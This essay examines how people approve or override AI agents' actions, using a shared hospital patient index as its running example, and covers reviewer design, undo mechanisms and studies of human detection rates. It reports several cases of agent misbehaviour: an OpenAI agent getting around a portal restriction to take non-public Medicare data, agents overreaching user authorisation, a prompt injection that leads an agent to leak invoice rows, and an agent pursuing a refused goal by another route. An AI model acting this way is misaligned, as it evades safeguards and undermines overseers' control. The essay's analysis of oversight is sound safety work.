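Sometimes the person who must consent isn't using the application that needs her answer. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies how the application can reach her through an OpenID Provider, a service that verifies people's identities. She then confirms her identity and gives consent on a separate device. B's officer could therefore approve a merge on her phone while A's agent runs on a server elsewhere.

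The request has to identify the approver, so the application that sends it must already know who that is. B could solve this by having its own system choose the person on duty and send the request.

These requests also expire. *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, documentation from the identity software vendor Curity, says the application can influence how long a request lasts and gives 90 seconds as an example. That may be enough for someone logging in to a bank, but an officer comparing two medical records would run out of time. A longer limit would help. Alternatively, the system can let the officer study the case first and send the request only when she is ready to decide.

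The consent message may tell the officer very little. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* limits it to eight characters, enough for a code that lets her match the request on her phone to the one on her screen. The Australian identity scheme ConnectID (2026) instead requires a readable statement of purpose in the same field. Even a full sentence could not hold the evidence for a merge, so she would need a separate screen to see it.

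Her consent may also be broader than she intends. In this kind of system, consent gives the application permission for a "scope", a named category of access. In Curity's example, the application asks for the user's email address and phone number. A scope called "merge records" could cover any merge until the permission expires, so the developer would still have to limit it to one pair of records.

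### When authority changes while the agent works

A permission can go out of date before the agent uses it. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace. The person responsible authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, she realises she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access management system.

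The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it misses the change. It closes a deal above $10,000, and the seller's agent accepts in good faith. The company cannot cancel the deal by itself, so its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff to another agent. If the buyer's agent had checked its limit again before committing, it would have found that the limit was $10,000 and stopped. They also want agents that are already working to be interrupted when a permission is revoked. The final check still works if the interruption never arrives, but without the interruption the agent could spend days negotiating a deal it cannot make.

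They also suggest that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before either commits. This could have helped prevent the purchase only if the person responsible had read the statements, or if software had compared the price with her new limit. Checking that the statements matched would not have been enough, because if the price was $15,000, both would have shown $15,000.

Mutual confirmation is better at catching misunderstandings. A's agent may use "merge" to mean listing two records under one person, while B's agent takes it to mean combining the files. Both would accept a request to "merge records 17 and 52". They would discover the disagreement if each had to state that the merge changes the index and leaves both files unchanged.

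In the hospital example, the evidence can go out of date as well as the authority. Suppose A's officer approves the merge on Monday and the index is due to run it on Wednesday. On Tuesday, B corrects the date of birth on its record. The officer and the agent still have permission, and the request still names the same two records, so the digest that MCP recommends may still match. But the dates of birth now differ, and the officer might no longer approve. If the request includes each record's version number, the index can detect the change and send the case back to her.

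Changes in authority inside A also have to reach the index. If A withdraws the agent's permission on Tuesday, the operator will not know unless A sends a notice or the index queries A's system just before the merge. If that system does not respond, the merge should wait. Otherwise the agent could use a permission during an outage that A had already withdrawn. This check matters even more in on-the-loop mode, where no approver has a chance to notice the problem before the merge takes effect.

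### Replacing the approver with an automatic reviewer

A third arrangement relies on an automatic reviewer and calls a person only when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer for Claude Code, the company's software-writing agent, which by default asks its user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic built the reviewer because users who face many such requests stop reading them closely.

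In auto mode, an action takes one of these routes:

- Actions on a fixed list, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed. The system drops broad permissions that would let the agent run any code it liked.
- Changes to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through the project's version history.
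- Everything else goes to a model that acts as a fast filter. It answers only whether to block the action, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
- If the filter blocks an action, the model examines the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and either allows the action or confirms the block.

When the system blocks an agent's action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the process ends. Most of the agent's actions never need a person's answer, but after repeated blocks it cannot continue without one.

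The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the tool results because a web page or file might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

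Under this design, the reviewer at hospital A would never see the evidence for a match, because that evidence is in the records, which reach the agent as tool results. The reviewer could judge whether A had authorised the agent to merge records, but not whether records 17 and 52 describe the same person. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own setting. If a user never named a computing job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up.

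One of the incidents behind the design closely resembles a bad match. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else. At A, however, choosing the closest match is the agent's task. The default rules also block changes to shared resources that the agent did not create, which could rule out nearly every merge. A would have to write an exception to allow merges, and which ones went through would depend largely on how carefully A worded it.

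An exception written by A alone would also decide how A's agent treats B's record. B could insist on its own reviewer, or the operator could run one for the whole network under rules that all the hospitals accept. Either reviewer would need to see the evidence as well as the request, so it would have to read text from records that an attacker might have altered. A conventional matching program could avoid some of that risk by comparing only fixed fields, such as the date of birth, and passing its score to the reviewer. Anthropic warns that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and auto mode lets some dangerous actions through. A's officer would therefore still need to see the merges that the reviewer allowed, as well as the ones it blocked.

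## How much can an override undo once a shared record has changed?

Some of the damage may remain even after hospital A's supervisor has the index separate two patients' records that were wrongly merged. The share that remains after an override is called residual harm. It depends on what the agent did, who used the result and how long the supervisor took to override it.

### Rollback, compensation and damage beyond repair

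An override can have three outcomes. A full rollback leaves everything as if the agent had never acted. A compensating action offsets the mistake but leaves some loss or trace behind. If neither is possible, the override can only prevent further damage.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a record exactly. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, and whoever reverses the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. The third condition is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed record.

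Suppose A's agent wrongly changes a patient's address in A's own file from 12 to 21 Mill Road. If the file keeps old versions and nobody has used the new address, the supervisor can roll the change back. If A has already posted an appointment letter to number 21, she can restore the address and send a second letter, which is a compensating action. But if the first letter contained test results, a stranger may have read them, and she can't undo that by correcting the address or sending another letter.

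An override cannot undo a disclosure, however quickly it comes. If A's agent sends C the wrong patient's psychiatric file, C can delete its copy, which stops the file from spreading further, but the doctor who read it still knows its contents. A backup doesn't help either, because A never lost the file. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

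A merge in a shared index can fail two of the conditions. A's supervisor depends on the index operator to separate the entries, so she can't restore the earlier state alone, even if nobody has read the merged entry. Once C has read it, nobody can fully roll back the merge.

### Why hospitals can't simply make the change together

Databases have a standard way to keep a change from taking effect in one place and failing in another, called two-phase commit. Suppose a merge requires three changes: the index lists both records under one person, and A and B each store that person's shared number in their own systems. With the index as coordinator, the process would go like this:

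1. The index asks A and B to prepare.
2. Each hospital checks that it can make the change, saves it without applying it and locks the record against other changes. It then answers yes or no.
3. If both answer yes, the index records a decision to go ahead and tells them to apply the change. If either answers no or fails to reply in time, the index tells both to discard it.
4. Each hospital does as instructed and releases its lock.

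Once B has answered yes, it can't back out, because A may already have received the instruction to apply the change. If B loses its connection to the index at that moment, its record stays locked until the connection returns, and a nurse who needs to update the record has to wait. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long transactions of this kind can cause severe slowdowns.

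If a person at B had two days to check the match, transactions between independent hospitals would be the longest. B would also have to let an outside organisation lock its patient records, which it has good reason to refuse.

Even if the hospitals accepted all this, two-phase commit guarantees only that either every system makes the change or none does. It doesn't check whether the two records describe the same person. If the match is wrong, every system records the mistake, and the transaction is over by the time the supervisor notices.

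### Sagas and compensating actions

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a transaction that would tie up a database for a long time into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

As a saga, the same merge might go wrong as follows:

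1. The index lists both records under one person.
2. A stores the shared number.
3. B refuses to store it, because its staff notice that the blood groups differ.
4. A removes the number, and the index separates the records.

Nobody has to hold a lock while B decides, but each step becomes visible as soon as it finishes, so C can look up the merged entry before B refuses. If A and B stored the number first and the index listed the records together last, B's refusal would come before C could see the merged entry.

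Sagas deal with failures partway through a task. A supervisor's override often comes after every step has succeeded, so no error triggers the compensating actions. She has to start them herself, and they must still be possible hours or days later.

### Undo for AI agents

Researchers first studied undo for language-model agents in the hope that it would let people check an agent's work afterwards. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than a proposal, such as a piece of code. An agent could save a copy of an email before deleting it so that the user can restore it. Nobody can unsend an email after a certain time, so for such actions Patil and colleagues proposed limiting the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read messages but not send them.

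*NaSh* (2025) suggested that online services should offer an undo routine for each operation and state the deadline for using it. When one operation relies on several services, the earliest deadline could apply to the whole operation. If A could reverse its part of a merge for 30 days but B could do so for only two, the supervisor would have two days to undo the whole merge.

Since then, researchers have built working recovery systems, but many restore only the agent's own surroundings. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a memory of what it tried. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that this is the easier part because software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can undo only some of the agent's changes to the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism of any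 kind in 27 of 435 works. Fewer still could reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

Some systems apply the saga directly to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. RAC, which Perera and colleagues built, instead logs each tool call as it happens. If a call fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, RAC goes back through the log and offsets each step, for example by cancelling a flight the agent booked.

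In the hardest test Perera and colleagues ran, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no stray bookings in two of three runs, and SagaLLM did so in one. With GPT-5.4, neither succeeded in any of three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could test it. Still, the task was much simpler than reversing a merge, since every booking had a matching cancellation and nobody else had used the bookings.

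RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool. This would be dangerous for records. If A's agent had sent a file to C and no tool existed to recall it, RAC would handle the disclosure as if there were nothing to undo.

Undoing an agent's change can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a legitimate edit of their own and tried several ways of reversing the agent's change. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the later edit every time. A method that compared versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

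The same thing could happen at A. If a clerk adds a new allergy to the file on Tuesday, restoring Monday's version to correct an address would delete the allergy. The supervisor needs to restore only the field the agent changed, and only if nobody has changed it since.

Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 115 of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the rest were more pessimistic. The count is weak evidence of how often agents cause irreversible harm, but the disagreement suggests that even people who study the question closely find it hard to say what can be undone.

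### Why a wrong merge is hard to reverse

In the standards from HL7, the main standards body for exchanging health data, a link is one of two ways to join records. It connects two records that remain distinct. In HL7's own example, hospitals A, B and C each keep their own records, and a message connects the patient's identifiers in a shared index. A second type of message removes the link. The merge in the three-hospital example is this kind of link.

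A merge in HL7's sense goes further. The system takes everything linked to one patient record, such as visits and test results, and links it to another. It then marks the first record as inactive, and some systems delete it. In the example, this could happen if a hospital has a file for each patient in its own system and combines the files because the index identifies the patients as one person.

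HL7's current standard, FHIR Release 5, defines an operation for merging patients but none for unmerging them. The merge operation is at maturity level 0, the lowest, in both Release 5 and the working draft, HL7's *Patient Merge* (2021). On unmerging, Release 5 says only that a system may keep a record of what it moved, to help with a "potential un-merge operation". A hospital can follow the standard without keeping this record, but it may then find it very hard to work out which test result came from which patient.

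Other systems may also miss the merge. HL7 gives the example of a program that downloads a patient's test results in January and then asks only for recent changes. In April, the hospital merges a second record into that patient's. When the program checks again in June, it doesn't receive the older results that came with the second record, because they don't count as recent. Such a program could also miss the reversal of a merge.

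Entries made after a merge cause a different problem, because they have only ever been on the merged record. Health Samurai's *Designing $unmerge*, a blog post by a company that sells software for matching patient records, describes a merge of two records for Anna Schmidt on a Monday. The clinic adds three visits on Tuesday, and on Wednesday someone discovers that the merge was wrong. The history shows where each older entry belongs, but the software can't determine which patient made the three visits. Health Samurai's product therefore lists such visits for a person to check before the unmerge.

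If the hospital adds up a patient's lifetime radiation dose while two patients' records are merged, the total is wrong for both. Separating the records doesn't correct a total that another system has already saved.

Even a system with an unmerge button may leave staff to undo much of a merge themselves. Magentus' *Unmerge two patient records*, a manual for the Cris radiology system, says that unmerging restores the original entries to the right patients, but that "there is no unmerge HL7 message", so unmerging doesn't update the separate archive that stores the scans. Staff have to correct the archive by hand, along with anything they entered on the merged record.

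People may also have acted on the record. In a case that England's health safety investigator HSSIB examined, an emergency operations centre identified a patient by the NHS number of another person with a similar name and the same date of birth. The hospital then registered her under that number. At first she received the right medicines, because a doctor prescribed them from the supply her family had brought. After a pharmacy review on the seventh day, the hospital switched her to the other person's medicines. She declined to take them, and the next day a pharmacist happened to notice an unfamiliar drug.

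This error was a wrong identity at registration, not a merge, and it involved no AI agent. But it shows how an error can pass from one organisation to another and become dangerous only days later. If she had taken a dose, correcting the NHS number on the eighth day couldn't have reversed it.

It is unclear how often wrong merges cause harm. Proffitt writes in *Overlays* that staff occasionally merge two different patients while clearing up duplicates, though choosing the wrong record at registration is more common. HSJ's *Thousands of patient misidentification incidents each year, including hundreds that cause harm* counted 58,537 identification errors at 166 NHS trusts between 2019 and 2023, of which 4,713 caused harm. Those figures cover every kind of misidentification, so they don't give a rate for merges.

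Agents could make reversal harder by acting on each other's changes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with what other agents did at the same time. For example, B's agent might see the merged entry, conclude that the patient has two appointments for the same scan and cancel one. Separating the records would not restore the cancelled appointment.

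### How exposure grows with delay

An override loses value as other organisations read the merged entry. In a simple model where they read it an average of r times an hour and the override comes after T hours, the expected number of reads before the override is rT.

If we divide the T hours before the override into n very short intervals, the chance of a read in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of no read in any of them is about (1 − rT/n)^n. This approaches e^(−rT) as the intervals get shorter, so the chance that someone reads the entry before the override is 1 − e^(−rT).

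The table uses an invented rate of 0.5 reads an hour:

| Time until override | Expected reads | Chance of at least one read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 39% |
| 6 hours | 3 | 95% |
| 24 hours | 12 | More than 99.9% |

To keep the chance below 5% at this rate, the supervisor would have to reverse the merge within about six minutes.

The formula assumes that reads are independent and arrive at a constant rate, but hospital reads often come in clusters. When a patient arrives, a receptionist, a nurse and a doctor may all open the record within an hour. If reads always came in groups of three, there would still be an average of three reads in six hours, but the chance of at least one read would fall to 63%. The average rate also doesn't account for the time of day, and a merge made at midnight may go unread until the clinic opens.

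Many reads do no harm. If only one read in ten led someone to act on the wrong information, the chance of at least one such action in six hours would be 26%. But some systems copy every change automatically, so the first read comes almost at once and even a quick override is too late to prevent it.

### Delays between organisations

The time until an override includes both the time it takes to notice a mistake and the time it takes to reach someone who can correct it. A staff procedure from HealthTrust tells employees in a North Carolina hospital division to email a specialist team when one record contains two patients' information. On Saturdays the team starts at 2:30 p.m., so an employee who finds the error at 2 a.m. has to wait more than 12 hours or escalate it to a manager. At 0.5 reads an hour, the record would be read about six more times during that wait alone.

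The delay can be much longer between organisations that have no agreed procedure. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent found a way around a restriction after the portal denied it access. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

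Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament. The times are Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | Event | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
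| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June. The two dates agree because it was still 18 June in the United States.

Most of the delay came before Services Australia knew that anything was wrong. The agency's systems had not detected the incident, which OpenAI found while reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours.

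Nobody could have reversed the retrieval of the files, even on the first day, but an earlier warning would have let the agency fix the weakness sooner. After a wrong merge, the same 83 days without a warning would do more damage, because B and C would keep using the record. Hospitals that share an index can agree on a procedure in advance, but OpenAI and Services Australia had none for an agent that was never supposed to be there.

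### Hold periods and provisional links

One way to keep an override useful is to delay when others can see the change. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something similar for agents. The system makes local changes in a separate copy of the agent's files, which it can discard. It holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox until software has checked the task as a whole. Once it has released an action, it can only record what happened and help with compensation.

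Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 test tasks, each of which led to a harmful outcome without intervention. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped it in 14. Chen and colleagues wrote the tests around the kind of failure Cordon addresses, in which steps that look harmless individually cause harm together, so this result may not carry over to other tasks. Cordon also relies mainly on automatic checks, whereas a hold period gives a supervisor time to review the action.

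A hold period on a merge prevents people and systems from reading the merged record until the period ends, but it also delays correct merges, which leaves duplicate records in place for longer. *Registration Mistakes Can Harm Patients Clinically* (2020) quotes patient safety expert Lorraine Possanza, who warns that a duplicate record can delay care or lead to the wrong care. She also says that after an incorrect match "the errors cascade".

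Suppose two in every 100 merges are wrong and the supervisor catches both after six hours. If other organisations read each entry 0.5 times an hour, they would read the two wrong entries six times before she reversed them. A six-hour hold would prevent those six reads, but it would also keep the 98 correct merges out of the index. Other organisations would then look up those patients 294 times during the hold and find incomplete records.

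With these invented numbers, the hold is worthwhile only if reading a wrong merge is more than 49 times as harmful as reading an incomplete record. The reading rate doesn't affect this ratio, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor. A 24-hour hold would raise the threshold to 196, since the supervisor would still catch the errors after six hours but the correct merges would wait four times as long. If she caught only one of the two errors, both thresholds would double.

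A network could shorten the wait where it matters most. If C books an appointment for a patient whose merge is on hold, the index could move that merge to the top of the supervisor's list. In an emergency, it could show C's doctor both records immediately, with a warning that nobody has confirmed the match.

This kind of provisional marking can also replace the hold. The index links the records at once but labels the link as unconfirmed until the supervisor checks it. C's doctor gets the fuller history and knows to ask the patient about anything surprising. The label doesn't reduce the number of reads, but it may reduce how often someone acts on a wrong match. It doesn't prevent disclosure, because if the match is wrong, the doctor can still see a stranger's file.

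If C saves the page as an ordinary document, the next doctor to open it may see no warning. C's system would also need to store the label with its copy and check with the index before anyone uses the copy again. Staff may stop noticing the label if it appears on every new link, so the network would do better to reserve it for matches with a specific reason for doubt, such as different first names.

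## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes in each mode?

Both modes depend on somebody noticing the mistake. If hospital A's agent tries to merge a father's record with his son's, an approver has to see the error before she consents, and a supervisor has to see it before a doctor at C relies on the merged entry. The detection rate is the share of wrong actions that the person stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions that she stops. Both rates matter, because an officer who refused every merge would stop all the wrong ones but also all the correct ones.

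Most measurements of how well people catch an agent's mistakes are of approval, and the largest comes from people using an agent to write software. The evidence on override is mainly about how often people step in, and little of it shows whether they do so at the right moments.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people with Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which can take over approvals from the user. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only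 the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
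| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check the commands that the automatic reviewer allowed, as organisations often do, would have added very little here, stopping 943 commands instead of 937. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people also tended to miss the commands that the software missed.

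The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's detection rate stayed flat. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, these figures compare different people. If the late group consisted of the testers who clicked through prompts fastest, some of the gap may reflect differences between the testers. Otherwise, the two likely explanations are that the testers were tired or that they had learned from 50 harmless prompts to expect another. A break would help with tiredness but wouldn't change that expectation.

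Anthropic's data on ordinary use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If two in every 100 merges at A were wrong, a perfect approver would still approve 98% of them. The figure for plans is also hard to interpret as a measure of error detection, because a user may reject a sound plan if she would rather do the job another way. But it does suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a series of separate commands.

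### How far to trust the result

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, says companies' reports about their own products typically lack, among other things, independent replication, complete denominators and a fair comparison. All three matter here. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making automatic review the default.

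The testers had little reason to care about the code, because it wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that the test environment was disposable. A records officer who knows that a false merge could hurt a patient might look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The choice of errors probably favoured the reviewer, which Anthropic built to block commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A "clearly dangerous" command is likely to be one of these. A false merge looks just like a true one unless someone examines the records, and the reviewer doesn't see the contents of the files the agent reads. Its 89% is therefore a very poor guide to how many false merges it would stop.

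Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. In its earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. That test included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the reviewer missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

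The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. At hospital A, an instruction to clean up duplicate registrations could likewise be mistaken for consent to a doubtful merge.

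Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic and held back others for a second test. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, neither figure is an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in normal use.

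The comparison of real sessions is the least reliable of these results. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, on how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing.

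The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 4,000 of the automatic ones. Anthropic's percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 96 harmful automatic ones, making automatic review look worse. Readers can't rule this out because Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

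Despite the 13.6% result, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense only if people do much better when they sit down to examine one important change than when they respond to a prompt in the middle of other work. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only people responding to prompts during other work.

### Independent tests of approval

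People caught far more errors in two independent studies that used other tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, and in seven it went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

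Some approvals of overreach weren't mistakes. Of these 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was away. Preference matters less for an approver at A, because whether two records describe the same patient is a question of fact.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested errors that an approver can't see in the request. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request is wrong only because the agent copied the raw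 rows into the file several steps earlier.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Hossain and colleagues gave them one of four displays, with 20 people per display:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
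| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people let through seven of 30 with each display. They also approved slightly fewer safe requests as the displays became more detailed, so part of the gain may come from general caution. The team did not preregister its analysis.

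An approver at hospital A faces the same kind of hidden consequence when linking two records also opens A's file to other practices. The prompt "link records 17 and 52" is like the short description. A better prompt would add that the link lets two more practices open the patient's psychiatric notes.

The frequency of errors probably explains part of the gap between the 13.6% caught in Anthropic's experiment and the 45% that volunteers caught with the shortest description. Hossain and colleagues made every second request unsafe, and Yan made seven in 18 overreach, so participants soon had reason to inspect each one. Anthropic's testers encountered only one dangerous command in a session and also had coding to do. Work on records is likely to resemble Anthropic's experiment, with rare errors and reviewers who have other work to do.

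Reports of real damage suggest that many failures happen because users don't review the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and identifies problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to take any action without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports don't show how often users catch mistakes, because people rarely report damage they prevented.

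Counting repeated approvals can also mislead an organisation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, reports that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, without coming to trust the agent more. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A's officer would be in the same position if she refused to merge two records and the agent then proposed a weaker link between them.

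### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have faced a related problem for years with software that warns clinicians about a prescription but lets them override the warning. In a 2017 study of alert fatigue, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite that study when they propose tracking how often a reviewer disagrees with an agent, because a falling rate may be a sign of fatigue.

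With medication alerts, though, a machine checks a person's decision, whereas an approver checks the machine's. Tired clinicians dismiss alerts and tired approvers accept requests, both choosing the answer that lets them get on with their work. Clinicians may also be right to override an alert, since it may be irrelevant to that patient. A hospital would have to check overridden alerts against the patients' circumstances to know how many real dangers clinicians missed.

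The finding about repetition applies to merges, because an officer who keeps receiving the same expired request may approve it the fifth time just to clear the list. Limiting repeats would reduce that risk, as would telling her what has changed since the last request.

### What people do when they can override

The main evidence on override comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

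Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users oversee agents, from approving each step to watching for trouble. It argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't measure how many errors people caught. The approval figure shows only how much people delegated, and people may interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to an error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

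The number of errors that users let pass is also unknown. Nine interruptions in 100 turns could mean that people caught nine errors out of nine, or nine out of 50, or that they stopped the agent for other reasons. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which would give them more chances to interrupt in each turn.

Users of Claude Code have an advantage over a records supervisor because they are usually watching their own project, and errors in software surface quickly, as Reid and colleagues note. A false merge can sit in an index for months without producing an error message, so A's supervisor may get no sign that she missed one.

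People seem to be less involved in an agent's work when the task is more complex. In Anthropic's data on almost a million tool calls by other companies' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The sample included agents that retrieved patients' medical records, though Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the results later.

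### Watching for rare mistakes

A supervisor who watches a dashboard of 50 merges a day, perhaps one of them wrong, has a job similar to the tasks psychologists use to study vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The supervisor has more to examine in each case than Mackworth's subjects did.

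Automation bias makes this harder, particularly if people see a system's suggestion before forming their own view. Someone who supervises a generally reliable system may also become complacent and stop checking. Mitchell and colleagues also describe the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which a person who only monitors a process gradually loses track of its current state and the reasons for it, and so is poorly prepared to take over.

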